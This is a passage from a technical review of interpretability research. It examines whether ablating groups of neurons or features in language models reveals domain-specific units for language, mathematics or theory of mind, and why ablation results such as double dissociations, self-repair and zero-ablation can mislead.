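When a language model sorted the groups by function, 42% of them concerned common phrases and only 9% concerned topics like football or abstract algebra. Groups based on influence may therefore look quite different from lobes. But Shilov and colleagues limited each group to 128 neurons, so they could not have found anything the size of a lobe.

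### How far this is from a lobe

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an ablation of a whole lobe. The code-and-math lobe contains roughly half of the 16,000 features at its layer, and the groups tested so far are much smaller. A hundred-feature component in Deng and colleagues' study averages about four features per layer across Gemma's 26 layers. Xu's ten heads were 4% of OLMo's total, and even Kendiukhov's modules in Geneformer average fewer than 600 features. Results from these groups can't be extended to a lobe, because a lobe could contain many small groups that do unrelated things but are useful on the same pages.

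The closest precedent in spirit is *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which applied independent component analysis, a standard method for finding networks in fMRI data, to the MLP outputs of three models. In Qwen2.5-3B, one network recurred in news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, while another appeared only in code. Removing certain networks, which typically contained less than 2% of the units, badly impaired the models. Those networks are therefore important, but such general impairment doesn't show what any of them does.

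It would be easy to ablate a lobe but hard to find a fair control. If the lobe contains 8,000 of 16,000 features, the only other group of that size that doesn't overlap with it is the rest of the dictionary. Smaller samples from inside and outside the lobe would avoid that problem, but they could still differ in how active they are on a particular text. The imaginary cluster M had 60 active features on a page of algebra and 4 on a page of a novel. A control with the same average activity over all text would probably have far fewer than 60 active features on the algebra page, so removing M would disturb the model more there than removing the control, whatever M does. A fair control would need features outside M that are just as active on algebra, but the clustering has put most of those in M.

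## Do whole domains such as mathematics have their own units?

Li and colleagues grouped features first and then asked what the features in each group had in common. Other researchers start with a domain, such as language or mathematics, choose the units that seem to matter for it, and remove them to see whether performance drops more in that domain than in others. Their results conflict, most likely because they chose the units in different ways.

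### A method from brain imaging

A localizer is a contrast between two sets of stimuli, only one of which should engage the process of interest. To find someone's language areas, neuroscientists record brain activity while the person reads sentences and while they read lists of made-up words, then keep the places that respond more to the sentences. They repeat this for each person because the borders on an average map may be wrong for that individual.

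AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same contrast on language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, and recorded the vector that leaves each layer. Every number in these vectors counted as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by Welch's t:

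t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are a unit's average activity on sentences and on non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the corresponding standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli in each set. The units with the highest t are the model's "language units".

Setting these units to zero did severe damage in all ten models tested. The table gives accuracy on SyntaxGym, a test of grammar, for three of them. (Gemma 2B is an older model than the Gemma-2-2b in which Li and colleagues found the lobes.)

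| Model | Intact | Without top 0.125% of language units | Without top 1% | Without 1% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81% | 46% | 27% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 80% | 54% | 79% |
| Gemma 2B | 80% | 38% | 25% | 66% |

Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with little except the word "fool" after losing its language units, but it finished the sentence correctly after losing the same number of randomly chosen units.

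This is good evidence that the models need these units, but not that they need them only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand its input, so it can't do any task posed in words. By contrast, people with damage confined to the language areas can usually still do arithmetic and reason.

### Language units or outliers?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a less interesting explanation for the damage. Some units in language models have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Storing these outliers' values imprecisely can be enough to ruin a model, so setting them to zero would be disastrous whatever their function. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method that selects units by differences in activity is prone to pick outliers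 because their activity is so large.

That last step doesn't follow for Welch's t, because large activity alone gives a unit no advantage in the ranking. Suppose a unit averages 3 on sentences and 1 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 4 in each set. Its t is about 5.5, and would stay the same if all its activity were 20 times larger, because the standard deviations would grow by the same factor as the averages.

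Outliers could still rank highly for another reason, such as responding very consistently, and some of the results seem to depend on a few critical units. In Gemma 2B, removing the top 46 of about 37,000 units cut accuracy from 80% to 38%. Removing 184 random units had almost no effect, but removing 368 cut average accuracy over three random draws to 66%. One draw that happened to include an outlier could explain this drop. Units with activity as large as that of the language units would be a better control.

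### A localizer for mathematics

To look for units involved in reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a localizer for the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. The localizer contrasts hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with easy ones, such as 7 + 15. They removed the top 1% of units from ten models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from the MATH benchmark.

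The researchers saw the pattern they expected from a specialized network in only three of the ten models. On average, accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for random units, and a single model (Phi-3.5-mini) accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. Some of the others had little accuracy to lose. Falcon-7B, for example, scored 25% before any ablation, the same as guessing among four options.

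In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a larger scale, using 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. As well as the arithmetic localizer, they used one for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. It contrasts 10 stories in which someone holds a false belief with 10 about an outdated photograph or record. Both kinds describe something untrue, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to think about a mind.

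In each model, Jamaa and colleagues removed the most active 1% of units by setting them to zero, then compared the damage with the effect of removing the least active 1% or a random 1%. Across the mathematics and theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the most active units did not do significantly more damage than the controls. On MATH, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the most active or random units. Removing the arithmetic localizer's units also did more damage on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks than removing the theory-of-mind localizer's units.

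Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their stimuli were too narrow, since the arithmetic localizer uses only addition and subtraction. They also suggest that looking only at each layer's output may miss the relevant computation. Another likely cause is the contrast itself. A unit that helps to add 151 and 192 may help just as much to add 7 and 15, so subtracting one condition from the other would cancel out its response. A unit that responds to three-digit numbers would remain. Comparing sums with ordinary prose would avoid this problem, but would also pick out every unit that responds to digits.

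The result for the least active units is harder to explain. If the ranking counts negative values as low, a unit with an activity of −20 would be among the least active, and setting it to zero would be a large change.

### Units for theory of mind

A theory-of-mind localizer with only ten stories per condition might fail because it is too small. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built much larger ones. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stimuli for each condition, 1,400 in all, modelled on materials from brain imaging studies. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. To understand an ironic remark, for example, a listener has to consider what the speaker really thinks.

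They set the selected units, at most 1% of each model's units, to zero in 20 models. As a control, they removed the same number of units that barely distinguished the two conditions. Removing the theory-of-mind units made the models worse at both theory of mind and pragmatics, and credibly more so than removing the control units.

The difference was small, however. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect on theory of mind was 0.25, only 0.06 more than the control's, and the effect on pragmatics was 0.30, or 0.07 more. The control therefore did about three-quarters as much damage in both cases. If these numbers are log-odds, as is usual for this kind of statistical model, a language model that began at 60% accuracy on theory of mind would lose about 6 points, of which only about 1.5 would be specific to the selected units.

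The evidence for selectivity is weaker still. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible drop on tests of general language ability, but they could not show that performance on pragmatics fell more than performance on general language. For some localizers, removing the units impaired the models' tracking of which object is in which box about as much as it impaired theory of mind. A false-belief story usually involves an object that someone moves, so these units may track the object rather than the belief.

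The effects also depended on which localizer was used, and came mainly from localizers based on false beliefs and economic games. The one based on communicative intentions, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, did no more damage than its control. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared units "suggestive", which seems right.

### Subtracting reading from mathematics

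Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, had much more success with mathematics. Their method, MathNeuro, selects individual weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, instead of units of activity. It gives each weight a score equal to its absolute size multiplied by the strength of the activity that passes through it:

S = |W| · ‖X‖

The researchers calculated the scores once on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and once on a test of reading comprehension or general knowledge. They took the top-scoring weights for mathematics and discarded any that also ranked at the top for the other test. Setting the remaining mathematics weights to zero nearly eliminated the ability of five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to solve GSM8K problems. Reading comprehension and general knowledge fell only about as much as when the researchers removed random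 weights.

Without the filtering step, removing the top weights for mathematics ruined performance on everything. In Llama 3.2 1B, the filter reduced the top 15% of weights for mathematics to less than 2% of the model's weights. More than four-fifths of the top mathematics weights must therefore have been top weights for the other test too.

MathNeuro also passed two tests that many ablation studies omit. Multiplying the selected weights by a small factor, usually 1.1, raised GSM8K scores by 4% to 17%. The selected weights affected performance on three sets of mathematics problems that the researchers had not used to choose them, but had little effect on five new tests of language and non-mathematical reasoning.

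It is less clear that the shared ingredient is mathematics. A model solves a GSM8K problem by writing out a chain of steps, whereas on the reading and knowledge tests it only has to choose an answer. If damage gives each token a 2% chance of going wrong, a single-token answer has a 98% chance of containing no errors, but a 100-token solution has only a 13% chance. Removing the weights made Llama's answers on GSM8K incoherent, while its other answers stayed readable. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because one of the new mathematics tests, MathQA, is multiple-choice. A test that required a long written argument about history or law would be a fairer comparison.

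In Llama 3.2 1B, the selected weights were spread roughly evenly across all the layers. If this result is typical, mathematics has its own weights, but they aren't concentrated in any one part of the model.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The largest study to date, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks. The tasks fall into four domains, each corresponding to a network in the human brain. The formal reasoning domain, which includes mathematics, has nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks involving code or simple algorithms.

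Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues used only pairs that the model solved correctly. They then scored every MLP neuron with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing the neuron's activity on one problem with its activity on the other. To score highly, a neuron must respond to the changed detail and influence the answer. The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

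They compared these sets in two ways. First, they measured the Jaccard overlap for each pair of tasks, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Then they ablated the neurons chosen for one task during a different task, giving each neuron the value it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Choosing neurons on one task and testing them on another avoids circularity.

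| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

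All six models showed the same pattern, and every result except the ablation for social reasoning was statistically significant. The neurons from other domains make a good control because the researchers chose the same number of them in the same way.

The overall figures depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs because it has the most tasks. A third of the formal-reasoning pairs consist of two arithmetic tasks, two logic tasks or two code tasks, and some of these tasks are nearly the same, such as subtraction in digits and subtraction in words. The average for formal reasoning therefore doesn't show how much arithmetic shares with logic. However, Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code share many more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do.

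Even within formal reasoning, most of the top neurons are specific to a task. A Jaccard overlap of 14.2% means that two tasks share about a quarter of their top neurons. This is far more than the 0.1% or so that two random sets of this size would share, but it doesn't suggest that a single group of neurons handles all of mathematics.

### Could shared wording explain the domains?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physical reasoning problems mention objects and materials, and social reasoning problems mention people and feelings, so neurons that respond to subject matter might produce the same four groups. Han and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways.

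They first ran the same analysis on the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It solved both problems in 77% of pairs on the language tasks, but in only 3% for formal reasoning, 5% for physical reasoning and 9% for social reasoning. These three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both problems in a pair. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but nearly all of this came from language. With the language tasks excluded, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the effect was only marginally significant.

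GPT-2 must represent the difference between words for feelings and words for materials, so this result counts against an explanation based on vocabulary alone. But the result isn't decisive, because attribution patching will find little in a model that hardly responds to the change between the two problems. A model that responds to the change but often gets the answer wrong would be a more informative comparison.

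The second control compared the tasks' prompts directly. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, and separately by each of four measures of how similar the prompts were in wording or meaning. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best of the other measures, based on a network that compares the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39, and the model's own initial token vectors scored 0.04.

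They also asked whether belonging to the same domain predicts neuron overlap after accounting for similarity. It did with all four similarity measures, but with the sentence network, tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 0.14 standard deviations more than others, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three. A better measure of meaning might shrink the effect further.

None of these measures takes the answers into account. Most of the arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks have a number as their answer, and attribution patching scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. Some of the shared neurons could therefore help the model write numbers, regardless of the calculation. A useful control would be a task that needs no arithmetic but has a number as its answer, such as recalling the year of a battle.

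### What the replacement leaves alone

Replacing a neuron's activity with its value from the alternative problem keeps the activity realistic, but changes only neurons that respond differently to the two problems. A neuron that responds to the minus sign might have an activity of 8 on both "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The replacement would then change nothing, and the neuron's attribution score would be zero, even if the model can't subtract without it. Pairs like this can reveal neurons that represent the numbers, but not neurons that determine which operation the model performs. Some of the code tasks change the operator, so they could reveal such neurons.

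This also makes small effects across domains easier to obtain. Neurons chosen for grammar probably have nearly the same activity on both subtraction problems, so the replacement barely changes their activity. This may partly explain why ablating language neurons lowered performance in other domains by only 0.5 points in this study, whereas removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units left models unable to do anything.

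Other kinds of ablation don't have this limitation, and Han and colleagues tried two of them on Qwen2.5-32B. For formal reasoning, the original method lowered scores by 32.9 points within the domain and 2.7 outside it. Replacing the neurons' activity with its average lowered them by 8.0 and 0.6 points, and setting it to zero lowered them by 6.2 and 0.7. The neurons are still clearly selective, but most of the original drop came from feeding the model misleading information rather than from removing the neurons.

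### Why the results differ

The studies of mathematics differ in several ways at once:

| Study | How the researchers chose what to remove | How they removed it | Parameters | Result for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Layer outputs more active on hard sums than on easy ones | Set to zero | 3–13 billion | Mixed |
| Jamaa and colleagues | The same contrast | Set to zero | 3–90 billion | Least active units mattered more |
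| Christ and colleagues | Weights with high scores for mathematics but not for other text | Set to zero | 1–8 billion | Selective damage |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons with a large estimated effect | Mainly replaced with value from another problem | 24–123 billion | Selective damage |

Model size is unlikely to be the main reason for the contradiction. Christ and colleagues found selective damage in some of the smallest models, and Jamaa and colleagues tested four of Han and colleagues' six models. The type of ablation mainly affects how large the damage is. It can't explain the contradiction either, because Han and colleagues' neurons remained selective when set to zero.

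The method of selecting units is a better candidate explanation. A unit's activity is a poor guide to its effect on the output, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes the same point about neurons for particular languages. In all 17 models it tested, ablating neurons with a large estimated effect on Chinese harmed Chinese more than English. Apart from its finding that most models have some language-specific structure, its conclusions depended on how the researchers measured importance. But Christ and colleagues succeeded without gradients, so a score based partly on activity can work with the right comparison text. Their comparison removed what mathematics shares with reading, while the localizer removed what hard sums share with easy ones.

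The kind of unit probably matters as well. A number in a layer's output is part of the residual stream, so setting it to zero erases whatever all the earlier layers have added there. Silencing an MLP neuron removes only that neuron's contribution. Separating these explanations would require applying both selection methods to the same neurons, with the same tasks and ablation, which none of these studies did.

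The tasks also differ. Han and colleagues used short problems that the model could already solve. AlKhamissi and colleagues used MATH questions, which require several skills and which many of the models they tested could barely answer.

The number of units explains another apparent conflict. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, sets of connections between a model's components that alone recover at least 85% of its performance on a task. They compared five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as grammatical agreement, with five that require reasoning or knowledge. The typical overlap was 15% between two form tasks, 11% between two reasoning or knowledge tasks, and 11% between one of each, so the overlaps showed little division into domains. Yet circuits for form tasks performed other form tasks better than they performed reasoning or knowledge tasks.

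Circuits that recover most of a model's performance must include many components that are useful for almost everything. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect when they enlarged their sets of neurons. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

### What this supports for mathematics

Some neurons and weights clearly matter much more for mathematical tasks than for most others. In terms of the five claims about the imaginary cluster M, Han and colleagues have good evidence that models use the information in these neurons and that removing them harms formal reasoning much more than other domains. Christ and colleagues' result supports the claim about removal, using a different method and much smaller models.

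"Mathematics" may still be the wrong name for the domain. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found that GSM8K performance depended on neurons selective for code, not on those selective for English, even though the problems are in English. Removing neurons selective for individual academic subjects did no more damage than removing random ones. These results, together with the overlap between mathematics and code in Han and colleagues' study, make it more plausible that a combined code-and-math group reflects something the model uses.

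Arithmetic also seems to rely on many rules rather than a single operation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that arithmetic neurons implement a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the result lies in a certain range, another when the two numbers are identical, and another to a pattern of digits. Ablating these neurons severely impairs arithmetic and leaves many other abilities comparatively unharmed, but no single neuron does the addition. A group of neurons can be selective for arithmetic because it contains many small rules that are useful only there.

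These results do not validate the lobe that Li and colleagues found. They grouped features by activity alone, while Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. The two methods could select very different parts of a model, and nobody appears to have compared them. Among the models in these studies, the closest to the lobe's own is the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which MathNeuro tested. The result suggests that such a model has weights specific to mathematics, but not that those weights are related to the features in the lobe.

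The lobe is also far larger than any set that has proved selective. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.1% of a task's neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points within the task's domain and 2.0 points elsewhere. Ablating the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The code-and-math lobe contains about half the features at its layer, so removing it could easily damage every domain even if the features most important for arithmetic are inside it.

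Finding that most influential features fall inside the lobe would not settle whether mathematics has its own unit either. Only features active on at least one version of a sum can get an attribution score above zero, and the clustering has probably already put most of those in the lobe.

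## Why can a successful ablation still mislead?

Ablating the neurons that Han and colleagues chose for formal reasoning harmed formal reasoning far more than other domains, and ablating the ones chosen for language mainly harmed language. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Studies of brains, artificial networks and a computer chip show that it can lead to the wrong conclusion, although many neuropsychologists treat it as the best initial evidence that two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind.

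### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, an injury impairs one ability and spares another. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates the weakness of this evidence with a damaged knee that stops someone from running but not from walking. Walking also uses the knee, but demands less of it. Removing the imaginary cluster M might likewise ruin the model's answers to long algebra problems but not to easy questions about a story, just because the algebra is harder.

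A double dissociation adds a second injury with the opposite effect, which a difference in task difficulty alone can't explain. The traditional conclusion is that the two abilities depend on separate modules and that each injury damaged one of them.

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) gives a counterexample, an artificial network that pronounces written words by way of their meaning and has no separable components. Damage could still leave it worse at concrete words, such as "bed", or at abstract ones, such as "loss". According to Malharin and colleagues, the location of the damage affected which deficit was more common, but random damage in either of two places could produce either deficit.

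Malharin and colleagues found much the same in a simpler network that connects letter units directly to units for features of meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and randomly cut between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. When they cut the connections from letters to meanings, most of the 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Cutting the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed performance on concrete words more.

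This is a lenient test, since any difference between the two kinds of word counts as a deficit, and some of 100 patients will probably fall on each side by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this point about another network, in which apparent dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. The risk is greatest for neuropsychologists who rely on single patients. Someone studying a model can repeat an ablation with hundreds of random subsets of a group and average the results, which did reveal a division of labour in Malharin and colleagues' network. Han and colleagues averaged over many pairs of tasks in six models, so this kind of chance probably doesn't explain their result.

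Averaging doesn't help if damage in one place disrupts another. *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (Young, Hilgetag and Scannell, 2000) simulated damage to the network linking the thalamus and the cortex, and tracked where activity fell. Every conventional method of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

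Damage can even restore an ability. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes the Sprague effect, in which an injury to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision and a second injury, to a midbrain structure on the other side, partly restores it. Read naively, the second injury would suggest that the midbrain structure's function is to impair vision.

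Zavaglia and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, one can infer what each part contributes only by testing every combination of intact and damaged parts. They summarize such tests with the Shapley value, which is the average amount that a part adds to performance over all the orders in which the parts could be put back. Suppose a model scores 90% on arithmetic with group A, group B or both, but 30% with neither. Removing either group alone changes nothing, so both look useless. The Shapley value of A is:

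½ (90 − 30) + ½ (90 − 90) = 30 points

B gets the same value, which correctly splits the 60 points between them. Three lobes would require testing only eight combinations, while thousands of separate features would require sampling the combinations. In either case, the result measures each part's share of the performance but doesn't describe what the part does.

Lesions can still be informative. Young and colleagues used a formal method to identify, reliably and in detail, which structures in a simple network contributed to which functions, but the method also requires knowing how the structures are connected. The psychologist Nick Chater accepts that double dissociation is not a general way to discover modules, but argues that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence against theories that cannot reproduce it. For example, some people with brain damage can still read familiar words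 but not made-up ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Nobody knows exactly what each part of a brain does, so it is hard to tell how often lesion studies reach the wrong conclusion. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, from the MOS 6502 family used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games.

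Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these were necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. Each transistor helps to carry out some simple function, such as adding two bits, and none is specialized for a game, but the usual reasoning would classify these as Donkey Kong transistors.

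Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). The transistors were causally relevant to *Donkey Kong*, but their role had nothing to do with the game. Similarly, a cluster that compares two quantities could be necessary for every mathematics benchmark and for no others, if the others happened not to require that comparison.

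Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. The equivalent for a language model is a task that isolates one operation. Han and colleagues' pairs of problems come closer to this, because the two problems in each pair differ in only one detail.

### Silencing a songbird

Suddenly removing a component can also disrupt others that don't depend on it for information. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) used a drug to silence an area called Nif in adult zebra finches. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Other birds, whose Nif the researchers had permanently destroyed, sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. They had not practised in the meantime,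 so they could not have relearned the song.

The explanation was in HVC, an area that receives excitatory input from Nif and is thought to generate the song's timing. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, activity in HVC dropped immediately and some of the bird's songs deteriorated. Both recovered over the next few days. A simulation produced a similar recovery when its neurons adjusted their own excitability to make up for the missing input.

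Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but not any information or computation from it, and instructive if it supplies something essential that isn't available elsewhere. Nif was permissive for singing. Similarly, silencing the motor cortex of rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, severely disrupted the skill, but rats tested 5 to 10 days after losing the same area could still perform it.

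In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Reardon (2015) reports the optogenetics researcher Karl Deisseroth's view that any manipulation may reveal only part of the picture, because the brain operates on several time scales. The kind of manipulation matters too. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used light to disturb Nif's connections to HVC for 200 milliseconds while four birds were singing, and found no significant change in the song.

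A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so nothing can recover as HVC did, and every ablation is like the drug in this respect. If later layers rely on M for a roughly constant input, removing it could ruin arithmetic even if M carries no information about the numbers. Replacing M's activity with its average would be a better test, because it keeps the constant part of the input and removes the variation. Han and colleagues' neurons passed this test, since replacing them with their averages still harmed formal reasoning much more than other domains.

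### Compensation by later layers

Suddenly silencing Nif in finches made it look more important than it was. In language models, ablation often makes a component look less important, because later components partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Hu and colleagues use both cases to make the point that an intervention's effect depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on the component itself.

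Some self-repair is a side effect of LayerNorm, a step that rescales the model's final vector to a standard size before the model converts it into scores for each token. Suppose the vector has length 6 in the direction of the correct answer and 8 at right angles to it, so its total length is 10 and the answer's share is 0.6. If the total length stayed at 10, removing a head that contributed 2 of the 6 would lower the share to 0.4. But removing the head also shortens the vector to 8.94, so the share falls only to 4/8.94, or about 0.45, and rescaling makes up for about a quarter of the loss.

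In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) isolated LayerNorm's effect by using a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The MLP in that layer runs in parallel with the attention heads and doesn't receive their output, so only LayerNorm could respond when the head was ablated. They also found neurons in late layers that counteract a head's output, and do so less when the head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

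Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four chat models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then changed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. A true backup would do nothing until the signal had nearly gone, then switch on. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead followed a straight line:

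E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer), "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. γ was negative for 52 of the components. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, for example, a component contributes −1 normally and +0.5 when the signal is gone. The component was opposing the signal and stopped when the signal was removed, which can look like compensation for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights.

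Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence that much apparent compensation exists before any ablation. It is weaker evidence for a single explanation, because the researchers only considered components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until almost none of their suppression remained, and backup heads contributed more.

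A small effect is therefore poor evidence that M is unimportant. One remedy is to remove the main components and look for others that become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this in GPT-2 small, which relies heavily on three heads to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers already knew of eight such backup heads. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the main three were removed raised this to 94%.

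Neuroscientists have used similar reasoning. *Methods matter*, a guide to disabling parts of animals' brains, describes two areas that can each produce rapid eye movements. Losing either one causes only a temporary deficit, but losing both causes a lasting one.

### Zero may not mean "no information"

Setting a neuron to zero sounds like deleting its message, but this is true only if zero is a neutral value. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Ahmad and colleagues' scale converts any replacement value v into a signal strength:

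λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint and Δ is the activity on the other statement minus the activity on the current one. For the true statement, Δ is 3 − 5 = −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a λ of −4, a signal for "false" four times as strong as a real false statement produces. Replacing the activity with a dataset average of 4.5 would give a λ of 0.5 and leave half the original signal in place.

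The relationship was linear only for λ between −1 and 1. Beyond the signal for the opposite answer, the later components' responses levelled off, so the effect of an extreme ablation may poorly predict effects in the normal range. Ahmad and colleagues' remedy is to apply several strengths within that range.

A single SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so zero is a more natural value for it than for all the features in M at once on a page of algebra.

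### What the SAE leaves out

Ablating SAE features can also mislead because the SAE reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly even when no features are set to zero. For example, if inserting the full reconstruction lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 80%, and removing M lowers it further to 78%, a comparison with the original model would attribute a drop of 12 points to M instead of 2.

Hoang and colleagues use two remedies. The first compares the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction, so that both contain the same error, but this measures M's effect in a model that the SAE has already disturbed. The second calculates the error before the ablation and adds it back afterwards, so that only the chosen features change. However, the error may contain some of the model's information about mathematics, which removing M would not remove. This is a real concern because the best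 SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested at the lobes' layer failed to explain 15% of the variance.

### A swap that works by the wrong route

Swapping in activity from another prompt can also mislead if the experimenter swaps only one direction within it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A network with three units shows how it works. Given a number x, the network sets a to x, b to 0 and c to x, and outputs 2b + c. Only c carries x to the output. Nothing uses a, and b is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but changing it would affect the output.

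Next, we choose a direction that mixes a and b equally, and replace the activity along it with its value from a run in which x is 6. The two runs differ by 4 in a and have the same b, but any change along this direction moves both units by the same amount, so the swap adds 2 to each.

| | a | b | c | Output (2b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| x = 2 after the swap | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

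The swap changes the output from 2 to 6 because the difference in a, which the network ignores, makes b nonzero. The result is the same as if the direction normally carried x to the output. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in the MLPs of real language models. They correct for the problem by dropping the part of the direction that later computation ignores and repeating the swap. In the example, that leaves only b, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

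Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about how common the problem is and how to diagnose it. The three-unit example still shows that when changing a direction produces a precise, correct-looking change in the answer, this does not prove that the model normally uses that direction. The imaginary swap that turned 12 into 13 would need to be checked for the same problem.

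### Finding a fact and changing it

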